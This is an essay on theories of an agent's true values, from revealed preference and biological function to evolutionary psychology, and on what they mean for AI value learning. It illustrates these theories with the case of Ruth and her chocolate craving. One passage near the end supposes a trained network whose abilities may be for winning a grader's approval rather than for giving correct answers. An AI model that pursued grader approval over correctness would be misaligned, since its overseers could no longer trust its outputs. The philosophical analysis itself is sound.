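# Identifying an agent's true values: accounts from function and flourishing, and the problem of regress

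## What does it mean to ask for an agent's true values?

An agent's true values are the values by which its choices, statements or cravings can be judged mistaken. The agent may be a person or another animal, and some writers extend the word to firms and machines. How to find such values is mostly a question for philosophy, in particular the theory of well-being and the philosophy of biology. It now also matters in practice for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, because building a system to serve people's values requires some idea of what those values are. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that "human values" is a flexible expression, and that writers often leave its meaning to intuition.

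One family of answers, functional accounts, identifies an agent's values by what the agent or its parts are for. The appeal of these accounts is clearest in a case where the more obvious answers fail.

### Behavior, statements, welfare and values

Ruth craves sweets and eats some most evenings, but she wishes she did not want them. She also decided years ago not to have children and has kept to that decision.

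Someone who wants to know what Ruth values could observe her behavior, such as buying chocolate and taking contraceptives, or ask for her stated preferences. They could also study her welfare, meaning what is good for her, or try to identify her values, meaning what she cares about. In most people these four agree closely enough that we treat them as the same in everyday talk, but in Ruth they differ.

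Ruth's behavior suggests that she prefers chocolate and that her complaints can be disregarded, while her statements suggest that eating the chocolate is a lapse. Her statements may be unreliable too, because people talk themselves into things. Suppose everyone in Ruth's office is giving up sugar, and she would never have minded the evening chocolate if she worked somewhere else. Then the craving may be closer to what she cares about than the resolution is, but we couldn't tell this from her purchases or her words. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) makes a similar point about work: a person who puts career before relationships shows the same ranking whether ambition or social pressure drives her.

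Welfare is another separate matter. Philosophers use the word, or its near-synonym "well-being", for what is ultimately good for a person, not what is good only as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well Being* divides theories of welfare into hedonist theories (pleasure is what counts), desire theories (getting what you want is what counts) and objective list theories (certain things are good for you whether or not you want them). The current edition places Aristotelian accounts, which tie a good life to flourishing, among the objective list theories.

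Suppose careful research showed that women like Ruth end up healthier and more content if they have children. That would be evidence about her welfare, but it would not show that she values having children. She could accept the finding and keep to her decision without being confused. Similarly, if Ruth spends ten years nursing her father and wrecks her back doing it, she may be acting on her values while damaging her welfare.

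Some theories bring what a person values and what is good for her closer together. On subjective theories, as PhilPapers' *Well Being* defines them, something is good for you only if you have a favorable attitude toward it, or would have one under ideal conditions. But it matters which attitude. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, separates wanting something in a merely behavioral sense, where a person is for some reason disposed to go and get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. Ruth may reach for chocolate the way people reach for their phones, without being attracted to it. If it does appeal to her, a desire theorist could count it toward her welfare even though she wishes she didn't want it.

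AI researchers have drawn similar distinctions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behavior reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interest or well-being, and values. In a research brief, IEAI (2026), the AI ethics institute of the Technical University of Munich, still treats preferences, instructions, interests and values as different targets. Gabriel uses "values" in a moral sense, to mean what a system ought to do by the standards of an individual or a society. Ruth's true values may include quiet evenings and a tidy garden as well as moral convictions.

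### Why preferences are not enough

Economists and machine learning researchers often start from revealed preferences, the preferences that a person's choices show. But as Gabriel notes, ignorance, addiction or discounting the future too steeply can lead people to choose things that harm them. People who have had little all their lives may also come to want little. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. If Ruth prefers a childless life because she cares about her work and her solitude, someone looking for her values wants to know that she cares about these things.

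Modelers do make some allowance for error. In a common model, the probability that a person makes a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice, the average value of its possible results weighted by how likely they are. The number β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. This handles random slips. Ruth's slips aren't random. She slips toward chocolate, at about nine in the evening, nearly every day, and the model turns a slip that regular into a strong taste.

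A better model of her errors would fix this, but behavior can't show which model is better. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this even for an observer who already knows the person's whole policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation. The observer has to split π into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation and represents what she wants. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

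Every reward function is compatible with a policy π under some planner, because one planner outputs π whatever the reward function. Ruth could therefore value nothing (R = 0) and still act as she does. She could also value exactly what she does at each moment, including eating every piece of chocolate, and never make a mistake. If we reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function in this second interpretation, she hates everything she does and always does what she hates most. All three interpretations predict her behavior equally well.

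The usual remedy for an excess of hypotheses is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that the absurd readings are among the simplest. They also argue that a sensible reading has a mirror image, about equally simple, in which the person wants the opposite. These simplicity arguments are less rigorous than the proof above, because program length depends on the programming language. They assume a "reasonable" language, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. Still, it is hard to avoid their conclusion that the observer must bring in normative assumptions, about what the person wants or how she errs, that observation alone cannot supply.

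Welfare economists and philosophers have proposed repairs of this kind, such as excluding choices made under addiction or correcting for bias and missing information. Edelman and colleagues object that preferences can't settle which conditions spoil a choice or how much information is full information, so the people who make the repairs end up relying on judgments about flourishing and authenticity. Edelman and colleagues want richer representations of value that still leave each person's vision of the good life open. But their objection suggests that if the repairs already depend on a judgment about what it is for Ruth to live well, it would be more direct to start from that judgment.

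Functional accounts appeal to a thing's function, which is what it is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function, the noise is a by-product, and a heart that can't pump has failed at something. Explanations and evaluations that appeal to an end in this way are called teleological, from the Greek *telos*, "end". Flourishing is living well as a member of one's kind, as an oak does with sound roots and enough light. These accounts are attractive because they include a standard for failure. We can tell that a heart is failing without appealing to preferences, and perhaps something similar holds for Ruth and her chocolate.

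Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also doesn't cover the facts a functional account uses, because the observer in the proof has access only to a policy. A functional account can draw on Ruth's ancestry, on how her body works now, or on the kind of creature she is. A trait's selected-effect function, for instance, is the effect that explains why selection kept it. But such facts may not settle what Ruth's true values are. Her taste for sugar probably served her ancestors well when sugar was scarce, while her decision not to have children runs against what selection favors. A crude appeal to evolution would therefore count the chocolate as right and the decision as the mistake, the reverse of what Ruth thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves dismiss the idea that human goals are roughly evolution's goals.

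Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the idea of function to machines, arguing that an AI system should meet the standards that suit its social role, such as the role of a good assistant. That works for an assistant because somebody gives it the role, but nobody has given Ruth one.

### Five tests

An account of true values can fail in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

The first test is *determinacy*, which requires an account to pick one answer among rivals. Revealed preference fails this test for the reasons just given. Determinacy does not require a complete ranking. Even after long thought, Ruth might have no preference between two careers without finding them equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that preference data cannot reveal a person's values in such cases, because there is no preference to record, and that the standards attached to social roles can produce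 the same kind of hard choice. "She has no ranking here" can still be a determinate answer. An account fails the test when it permits both "she wants chocolate" and "she wants to be rid of it" and offers no way to decide between them.

An account must also leave *room for error*, so that the agent can fail by its own standard. If whatever Ruth does counts as what she values, her choices can't be wrong. If we instead take her word for what she values, her choices can be wrong but her statements can't. In the office version of her story, both must be open to correction.

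The account also has to specify the *boundary* of the system that has the values. Ruth is the obvious candidate, but it could also be her brain, the circuits behind the craving, or her genes. If an app on her phone reorders chocolate when the cupboard runs low, a boundary drawn around whatever keeps the habit going would include the app.

An account has a *stopping point* if it doesn't need an endless series of further grounds. Suppose Ruth's hunger has a purpose only because it serves her body, her body has a purpose only because it serves something else, and so on without end. This is an infinite regress, a series with a first member but no last, in which each member leads to the next. Many regresses are harmless. For example, every natural number has a successor, and this causes no problem for arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates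 the troublesome kind with a bag of sugar. Anne borrows it from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne has sugar, but everyone in the chain borrowed theirs, so the chain doesn't explain how there came to be any sugar.

A regress is vicious when it stops a theory from explaining what it is meant to explain, so whether it is vicious depends on the question. The philosopher Ricki Bliss, whose view the entry discusses, makes this point about chains in which each thing exists because of the next. In Anne's case, we can say where Anne got her bag (from Breanna), but not why there is any sugar in the chain. Likewise, an endless series is a problem for an account of how there come to be purposes at all, but not for one that only has to trace one purpose to another.

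The last test is *ownership*, which requires that the values be the agent's and not merely assigned to it. A hammer shows why this test is needed. Its purpose is reasonably determinate, it can fail at that purpose, and it has clear boundaries. The series also stops if the carpenter's purposes need no further ground. But the hammer doesn't value driving nails. People gave it that purpose for their own reasons, and a functional account of Ruth has to show that she isn't in the same position. Ownership is in tension with room for error. The further a standard is from anything Ruth would recognize, the more room it leaves for her to be mistaken, but the harder it is to see why the standard is hers.

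### The case that there is nothing to find

All of this assumes that true values exist. Charlie Steiner, in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that people contain no ready-made set of them. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure of what you want stops being a good measure when you optimize hard for it. For example, dolphins rewarded for each piece of trash they bring in from their pool learn to tear the trash into smaller pieces. This example illustrates the law because everybody can tell that the trainers wanted a clean pool. Statements of the law tend to generalize from such cases and assume that there is always a fixed set of true values that the measure fails to capture.

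Steiner denies the assumption. A human being is a physical system, and anyone who wants to infer a person's preferences has to choose a model of her and her environment. Ruth could be a single agent who wants to be healthy and has a fault that appears at nine in the evening. She could be two competing systems that share a body. Or she could want both health and chocolate and compromise between them every night. According to the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, several such models can be acceptable even given complete knowledge of a person's brain, and accepting one doesn't make the others wrong.

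Steiner's position goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns behavior alone. It also has weaker support, because it rests on an argument about what interpretation involves, and the difficulty of inferring something does not prove that there is nothing to infer. The position still leaves room for values. In the dolphin story, every reasonable model of the trainers gives the same answer, and that agreement is enough to say that something went wrong. Where the models differ, Steiner would choose among them partly by how people want others to model them. Ruth's wish that her craving not count as one of her values would then be part of the evidence. Steiner acknowledges that this procedure is circular, since it uses her preferences to decide how to find her preferences, but thinks the circularity is acceptable.

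*Goodhart: Endgame* fairly challenges anyone who still hopes to find true values to explain how their method models people, say why that way is good, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. One reply is that a thing can have many descriptions without having many goals. An engineer who writes a goal into a robot's code can also describe the robot as a set of circuits, each with its own target, and there is still no doubt about which goal she wrote. Ruth has no such code, so a functional account has to find something else about her, in her ancestry, her body or her way of life, that fixes her goals as firmly as the code fixes the robot's.

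## How can a history of selection give something a function?

We can start with Ruth's ancestry, because philosophers of biology have long used ancestry to explain how a heart can be for pumping blood when nobody designed it. Garson describes two puzzles about this in *Function and Teleology*. People explain why hearts exist by saying that they pump blood, yet a heart has to exist before it can pump anything. It is also puzzling how a heart can fail, because a broken camera fails to do what its manufacturer made it for, but a heart has no manufacturer.

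### Wright's definition and the leaking hose

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition with two clauses. X has the function Z if and only if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z results from X's being there.

Manufacturers fit windshield wipers because they clear water off the glass. Similarly, hearts still exist because they pump blood. Animals whose hearts pumped well left descendants with hearts, so the pumping of earlier hearts explains why later ones exist, and no effect comes before its cause. Hearts also thump, but the thumping had nothing to do with their survival, so clause (a) excludes it.

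Wright wanted one formula for the functions of both tools and organs, but his formula covers too much. Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that leaks noxious fumes. Every scientist who tries to seal the leak passes out, so it stays open. The leak is there because it knocks people out, and people pass out because it is there, so both clauses of Wright's formula hold. Yet it would be bizarre to call knocking out scientists the leak's function. Boorse also gave the example of obesity, which can sustain itself by keeping a person sedentary.

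These cases raise a problem for finding Ruth's values this way. Suppose her chocolate at nine makes her sleep badly, and her tiredness makes her want chocolate again the next evening. The habit persists because it spoils her sleep, and she sleeps badly because of the habit. By Wright's definition, the function of the habit is to spoil her sleep.

Wright eventually accepted a version of the objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes his example of a man who grips an electrified pole and can't let go because of the current. The original definition implies that his grip has the function of letting the current run through him. In 2010 Wright added that the effect that keeps a thing in place must be a "virtue", which he took to mean an adaptive effect for the products of natural selection.

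### Adding a history of selection

Other philosophers had already made selection part of the definition of function. On their selected-effect account, an effect is a trait's function only if the trait outcompeted its rivals because of that effect. The leak did not outcompete other leaks by being better at knocking out scientists, so it has no function, and neither does Ruth's cycle of chocolate and bad sleep.

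Karen Neander's 1991 version covers the parts of organisms. In her account, a part's function is what earlier parts of the same type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, through their own offspring or their relatives', and so caused selection to favor the genes for that part.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a broader definition, under which a thing can have the function of doing F in either of two ways. It may be a copy of earlier things that did F, and exist because they did F. Hearts have their function in this way. Or a device whose own function is to do F may produce the thing as its normal means of doing F, in which case the thing's function derives from the device's. The definition therefore also covers learned behavior, words, customs and tools.

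Millikan also claims that people's conscious intentions have functions that match their content. If so, Ruth's decision not to have children has the function of keeping her childless, even though the brain that made the decision exists because brains like it helped her ancestors have children. Millikan's account therefore does not make the decision a malfunction, but it does supply two conflicting standards, with no obvious way to rank them.

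Both definitions allow something to have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart can't pump, but it descends from hearts that did, and their pumping is part of why it exists. Failure can even be the usual outcome. The function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, even though most sperm never do.

Critics often object that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is describing what functions are, not what people have in mind when they use the word. People recognized water long before anyone knew it was H₂O, and she thinks Harvey could likewise recognize the heart's function without knowing that a history of selection made it the function.

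Traits can also outlive their functions. Selection once favored the forelimbs of the emu's ancestors for flight, but an emu's vestigial wings are not defective because they can't fly. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore count only recent selection as giving a trait its function. For Griffiths, "recent" means a period long enough that the trait would probably have started to decline if it had done nothing useful. Sugar has been cheap for only a few centuries, which is probably not long enough, so Ruth's sweet tooth would keep whatever function it had when sugar was scarce.

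A deeper objection is that selection may not be what gives something a function. Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, cites Mark Bedau's case of crystals that undergo natural selection in a lifeless world where nothing has a function. Nguyen adds the reverse case, a simple living cell that biologists assemble from molecules. One of its parts takes in resources and uses them to keep the cell going. That part seems to have a function, even though the cell has no ancestors and so no history of selection.

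Nguyen answers the obvious reply, that the function comes from the biologists' intentions, by imagining a biologist with a head injury who builds an identical cell but believes that the same part stores information. The part still seems to have the function of handling the cell's resources, though nobody intended that function. This would not persuade Millikan, who already accepts that if an exact double of you came together by accident, its heart would have no function.

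Buller discusses a fruit fly gene, segregation distorter, that is more troubling for the question of values. In males with one copy of the gene, it disables the sperm that carry the rival version. A formula based only on what selection favored would make disabling those sperm the gene's function, even though the fly gains nothing from it. Neander's definition may avoid this result, because it is based on what helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes. But the case shows that selection can favor an effect that doesn't benefit the animal itself, which is a problem for the ownership test.

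### Cummins and the heart that cannot pump

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejects an assumption behind all these definitions, that a thing's function explains why it is there. He allows that this works for a sundial, where somebody put the pointer there because its shadow tells the time. But suppose the pointer is a piece of stone that fell from a ruined building, and the local people have told the time by it for centuries. Telling the time is now its function, but this does not explain how it got there.

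Nobody put hearts in animals for a reason. Cummins concludes that biologists who assign functions are explaining something else, which is how a system manages to do something complicated. They break its ability down into simpler abilities of its parts, as one might explain how an assembly line produces a car by saying what the worker at each station does. His definition of what philosophers now call a causal-role function runs roughly as follows. A part x of a system s has the function φ, relative to an analysis A of how s is able to ψ, if and only if

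(i) x is able to φ in s, and

(ii) A correctly explains how s is able to ψ, in part by citing x's ability to φ.

The heart's function is to pump, relative to an analysis of how the body transports oxygen. This account fits much of what physiologists do, since they usually study what an organ does now rather than its history. It also handles some cases that are problems for accounts based on survival. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, biologists would still say that their wings enable them to fly, and would still explain how.

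The problem is that, under clause (i), a heart too diseased to pump does not have pumping as its function, so it hasn't failed at anything. Cummins explicitly says that a thing with the function of pumping must be capable of pumping. He also sets aside what designers and users intend, so he can't appeal to their intentions to say that the heart has failed.

The diseased heart belongs with other hearts, most of which can pump. Millikan thinks a defective thing belongs to its group because of where it came from, and this heart grew from genes that spread because earlier hearts pumped. Resemblance isn't enough, because a piece of driftwood can look very much like an oar without being one. Nor is it necessary. A can opener built on a completely new principle may resemble no earlier can opener and can still be one, even if it doesn't work, because somebody made it to open cans.

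Causal-role functions are also very common. Clouds have the function of making rain relative to an analysis of the water cycle, and the appendix has the function of making people vulnerable to appendicitis relative to an analysis of how they get it. Garson thinks that objecting to this misses the point, because Cummins is describing a method of explanation and doesn't claim to pick out a special class of things with purposes. That seems right, but it doesn't help with Ruth. Her craving has one causal role in an analysis of how she puts on weight and another in an analysis of how the corner shop stays open, and we can't learn what she values from either.

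Godfrey-Smith holds that historical functions and causal-role functions are both real and should be kept apart. Judging whether Ruth's craving is a mistake requires a kind of function that a thing can have without performing it, and only historical functions clearly allow this.

### Telling a function from a side effect

History still has to show which effect selection favored. Suppose an inherited variant makes an animal's heart pump a little more strongly and also beat a little more loudly. Carriers leave 1.1 offspring on average, and the others leave 1.0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every animal have a single parent and inherit that parent's version. The ratio r of carriers to non-carriers then grows by the same factor in each generation:

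rₙ = r₀ × 1.1ⁿ

If carriers start as 1 percent of the population, they make up half of it after about 48 generations and 99 percent after about 96.

We can imagine the same history with one of the effects blocked. If we muffle the extra noise, carriers still leave 1.1 offspring and still take over. If we leave the noise and remove the extra pumping, they leave 1.0, the same as everyone else, and the variant has no advantage. Pumping therefore passes the test, and the noise is a side effect. Although every carrier's heart was both stronger and louder, only the extra pumping caused the variant to spread.

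The test works only when there are rivals to compare. Garson describes a case where a gene variant spreads through a small population by chance, and the environment then changes so that nobody could survive without it. Since everyone already has the variant, there is no variation for selection to act on, and under strict versions of the theory it has no function. Under a weaker version, which Buller distinguishes, it does have a function, because it helped its bearers to reproduce.

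### What is a taste for sweets for?

The same test gives a much less satisfying result for Ruth's sweet tooth. Suppose the variant strengthens the taste for sweet things, and carriers again leave 1.1 offspring against 1.0. Carriers eat more ripe fruit, so they take in more calories. The extra calories help more of them survive lean seasons, so they have more offspring.

If we block the calories, so that fruit tastes just as sweet but provides no energy, carriers drop to 1.0. They also drop to 1.0 if they get the calories but die in lean seasons at the same rate as everyone else. Blocking the extra reproduction trivially removes the advantage, since the advantage consists of extra offspring, so every link in the chain passes.

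The test picks out the effects that the advantage depended on, and in a single chain the advantage depends on every link. The test could exclude the heart's noise only because the noise was not part of the chain that led to the advantage. In the heart's chain, pumping moves the blood, the blood carries oxygen, and the oxygen keeps the animal alive. Physiologists say that the heart is for pumping because pumping is its own contribution, while the later steps also need other organs. By the same convention, the taste would be for getting sweet food into the mouth. But the convention exists to divide the body's work among its parts, and it is hard to see why it should also settle what a person values.

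What counts as a failure depends on which link we choose. If the taste is for sweetness, chocolate made with an artificial sweetener gives Ruth everything the taste is for. If it is for calories, the sweetener doesn't provide them. If it is for survival, real chocolate might be a mistake when she eats enough to harm her health. If it is for reproduction, her decision not to have children keeps it from serving that function. Each of these is a standard by which something in Ruth's life could count as a failure, so the account allows for error. But it fails on determinacy, because the same history supports all four standards.

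### Flies, food or small dark things

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades, usually with the example of a frog. A frog snaps its tongue at passing flies, but it will also snap at a BB pellet. Some state inside the frog connects what it sees to the snap, and Bergman lists the usual candidates for what that state represents: a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving object. If the state represents food, the frog has misperceived the pellet, but if it represents a small, dark, moving object, the frog has perceived the pellet correctly and was only unlucky.

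The dispute matters because many philosophers want to use biological functions to explain what mental states are about, an approach called teleosemantics. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection is that this approach can't assign determinate functions to the mechanisms behind these states.

The blocking test rules out one of the three candidates. If the frog's ancestors had lived in a pond with no flies but plenty of equally small, dark, lively and nourishing beetles, they would have done just as well, so it didn't matter that their prey were flies. It did matter that the prey were nourishing, because frogs that fill up on pellets starve. It also mattered that the prey were small, dark and moving, because the frogs wouldn't have snapped at anything else.

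Jerry Fodor, the best-known critic of the approach, thought the problem showed that selection can't be what gives the frog's state its meaning. In the ponds where frogs evolved, the small dark things that moved were nearly always flies, and flies were food. Frogs that snapped at flies and frogs that snapped at small dark things would have caught the same prey and left the same number of offspring, so selection could not favor one over the other. Fodor's conclusion goes a little too far, since the beetles show that selection can depend on one of two properties that always occur together. But his objection still applies to the choice between food and small dark things.

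Millikan holds that the frog's state represents food. She looks at the systems that use the state, first the tongue and then the digestive system. They benefit the frog only when the thing in front of it is food, so the state has to correspond to food to perform its function. On this account, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at the pellet, as most people would expect. The drawback is that the state represents a property the frog's eyes can't detect.

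Neander starts instead with what causes the state. Collier explains in *Seeing Past Causes* that, on Neander's 2017 theory, a state represents F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. Size, darkness and movement affect a frog's eye, but nutritional value does not, so the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. This fits the way neuroscientists describe the cells involved, but it implies that a healthy frog snapping at a pellet has made no perceptual error. Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander limits the theory to simple forms of cognition that do not involve concepts, so it does not cover Ruth's decision about children.

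One could also say that the frog's state has no definite content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* considers this option for neurons that might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. People may disagree about which of these is right, but they are reluctant to say that there is no right answer. Accepting this conclusion would probably also mean accepting that many states in the human brain have no definite content, which is hard to reconcile with cognitive science.

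Applied to Ruth, Neander's approach suggests that her taste is for sweetness, and Millikan's suggests that it is for nourishment. They apply only loosely, because the frog debate is mostly about what a creature perceives, while Ruth's taste concerns what she wants. But neither answer makes her chocolate a mistake, because real chocolate is both sweet and full of calories. To agree with Ruth that it is a lapse, we would have to follow the chain as far as her health, and to agree with her about children, we would have to stop before reproduction. The history of selection gives us no reason to stop there, so we would seem to be choosing the link to fit the values we already think she has.

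### Functions acquired by learning

Selection need not take generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several writers who think functions can arise within a single lifetime, including David Papineau, who appeals to learning, and Fred Dretske, who appeals to conditioning. In 2011 Garson proposed a more general account of how this can happen. In evolution, successful variants leave more copies of themselves. Connections between nerve cells mostly don't make copies, but some last while others disappear. Garson argues that this uneven survival, or differential retention, should count as selection too. On his account, if two connections compete for the same target cell and one lasts because it carries a signal more reliably, then carrying that signal is its function.

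Learning gives Ruth functions that her ancestors did not have. Suppose that in her twenties she tried running, television and chocolate as ways to unwind after work, and only the chocolate habit lasted, because it relieved her tension best. We can apply the blocking test to this much shorter history. The habit would have faded without the relief, but it might have lasted just as well without the calories, provided the chocolate tasted the same. Whether she had children made no difference. Effects that come too late to influence what she learns fail the test, so learning separates some links that evolution could not. The sweetness, the pleasure and the relief may all still pass.

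The approach is also useful for the office version of Ruth's story. If her resolution to give up sugar survives only because her colleagues approve of it, then its function is to win approval, which supports the suspicion that it isn't really about sugar. Her decision not to have children may have lasted because it protects her work and her solitude, and it would then have a function that doesn't depend on reproduction. This is the most promising thing a selection account offers someone looking for Ruth's values. But a smoker's habit gets a function in the same way, because differential retention favors whatever lasts, whether or not the person would want it to last.

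Counting differential retention as a source of functions may also give the leaking hose a function. Suppose a laboratory has ten leaks. Nine give off harmless steam, and someone soon repairs them. The tenth survives because it knocks out everyone who comes near. It has outlasted the others because of what it does, which looks like differential retention. In later work Garson restricts the theory to members of a population, where one member's survival affects the chances of the others. Competing nerve connections meet this condition, but the leaks probably don't. It is less clear whether Ruth's intentions and habits do. Her ways of unwinding compete for the same evening, but her decision about children may never have competed with an alternative.

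Trained neural networks raise the same questions. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John distinguish the criterion by which an optimization process selects its products from any goals the products have. In training, the criterion is a score, and the process adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to improve that score. If part of a network persists because it raised the score, that part might have a function under Garson's proposal. The proposal fits imperfectly, because ordinary training keeps modifying one network rather than selecting among several. Reinforcement learning is a closer fit, since it often samples several attempts and strengthens whatever led to the better ones.

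Suppose that training rewards a network whenever a grader marks its answer correct, and that the grader is always right. Blocking either the correctness of the answers or the grader's approval would remove the reward. Both therefore pass, as with the frog, and the history doesn't determine whether the network's abilities are for giving correct answers or for getting the grader's approval. Engineers could run the training again with a grader that sometimes makes mistakes, which nobody could do with Ruth's ancestors, but this would produce a second network with a different history, and its functions would not settle what the first one's were.

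## Are people's true values the ones evolution selected for?

A more careful proposal uses selection to explain what people care about without assuming that they care about reproduction. It lets us take Ruth's ancestry into account without concluding that she ought to have children. The proposal comes from work on value learning, which aims to build AI systems that learn what people value and act on it. Such a system needs a definition of what it is supposed to learn.

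### Dearnaley's proposal

Roger Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, suggests defining people's true values using evolutionary psychology, which studies behavior as a product of natural selection. He offers this as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. Under CEV, an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on the desires that converge. Dearnaley objects that it is very hard to tell whether this process converges at all, or whether it has only one possible result. He wants a definition based on a science that explains what people value and why, and that includes a "theory of errors" about when they go wrong.

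Dearnaley starts from the premise that selection shapes behavior just as it shapes anatomy. A beaver's dam is therefore part of the beaver's extended phenotype, the effects its genes have outside its body. Dams don't reproduce, so selection favors beavers whose dams are good for beavers. Dearnaley puts AI systems in the same class as the dam, as human tools that people should build to serve human interests.

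A dam serves one family of beavers, but people live in large groups of mostly unrelated members. Dearnaley thinks the sense of fairness that evolved in such groups gives every member a claim, and that today the group is all of humanity. He concludes that the "human values" an AI should learn are the preferences about outcomes that evolution selected for in people. His examples include flowers, parks, temperatures around 75°F, honesty, and freedom within limits. Some of these preferences are compromises. Each of us might like all the money in the town's bank vaults, but we also have dispositions that let us live in a society where most of it belongs to other people.

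These adaptations don't rank every pair of outcomes. Suppose we write A ≻ B when shared human intuitions clearly favor A over B. This is a partial ordering, which means that some pairs have no ranking. A utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, is compatible with the ordering if

u(A) > u(B) whenever A ≻ B

Many utility functions meet this condition. They all rank human survival above extinction, but they may differ in how they balance individual rights against group cohesion. Dearnaley would accept any of them as a goal for an AI. A ranking can have gaps and still be determinate, as with Ruth's two careers, but these gaps are wide. A definition based on what nearly everyone shares leaves out much of what distinguishes Ruth from her neighbors, including how she weighs solitude against family life.

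Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of plausible stories that are hard to test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists untestability and storytelling among the objections to the field. These problems matter less than they might seem to, because he is defining a target for research and doesn't claim that anyone has reached it.

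The theory of errors is a more serious difficulty, because it relies on what evolutionary psychologists call mismatch. Human values suit Stone Age hunter-gatherer life in Africa fairly well and industrial life less well. For example, people who love sugar and can buy it cheaply get diabetes. Dearnaley expects a competent AI to ask whether it should respect the values people have, the values they would have if they had evolved for present conditions, or a compromise between the two. It could also invent a better version of the weight-loss drug Ozempic, which would mostly remove the problem.

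He concedes that evolutionary psychology doesn't say which of these is right. He proposes that the AI discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and so on, and "also were more evolved". So he ends up relying on CEV, which he set out to replace, to decide what counts as a mistake.

### Objections and replies

One commenter on the post made this point, saying that the proposal continues CEV rather than replacing it. Dearnaley largely agreed, and conceded that his subtitle, which calls the proposal an alternative to CEV, oversimplified. He still thinks evolutionary psychology is a firmer place to start, with reflection used mainly where evolved values have become harmful.

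Another objection is that human values conflict with one another and aren't always safe. An AI that copied them might copy ambition and the urge to dominate. Dearnaley replied that he means only the values that the great majority of people share, and that an AI should learn to serve human values without having all of them itself. For example, an aligned AI would endorse people's right not to be killed without claiming that right for itself. This addresses the danger of an AI copying harmful values, but it makes the definition depend on how much people agree. The objector thought politics suggests something closer to an even split. Dearnaley left open what to do if a few percent of people turned out to carry genetic variants that give them different values.

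Tribalism also came up in the thread. Our ancestors favored their own group over strangers, so an AI that infers our values from our evolution might learn to do the same. Dearnaley accepted that people did this on the savannah, but argued that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. But if human values are the adaptations people have, and favoring one's tribe is one of them, then it is a human value. Dearnaley excludes it because it now works badly, and that judgment requires a standard other than the adaptations themselves.

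The sharpest exchange was about whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. Dearnaley calls granting it a "maladaptive category error" because the dispositions behind moral concern evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures. He predicts that a future human species that had evolved alongside well-aligned AI tools would find talk of AI rights confused. A commenter replied that, by their own values, a sentient being's suffering matters even if caring about it is maladaptive.

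Dearnaley replied that he was only giving practical advice to readers who don't want humanity to die out. The reply is reasonable, but it appeals to something those readers already care about. Without that appeal, the commenter would have no reason to drop a concern just because it is maladaptive. The attitudes of the imagined future humans don't provide a reason either, since those would be their values and not ours.

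### Adaptations and fitness

Biologists have a standard explanation for how people can care about things that do nothing for their reproduction. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) describes organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", arguing against the view that people adjust their behavior to leave as many descendants as current conditions allow. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the paper's reason, which is that selection can't tailor an individual's behavior to a particular situation. Selection can only spread traits that worked in the past. If taste adjusted to promote fitness, the entry adds, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

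Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, writes that human taste buds are the same as they were fifty thousand years ago, but a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate.

One could object that this confuses how a thing works with what its goal is. The chess computer Deep Blue only executed instructions, and it still makes sense to describe it as playing to win. But Deep Blue's instructions compared moves by the positions they led to. If taking a queen would lose the game, and the computer could search far enough ahead to detect this, it didn't take the queen. Ruth's taste buds don't evaluate chocolate by how eating it would affect the number of her descendants.

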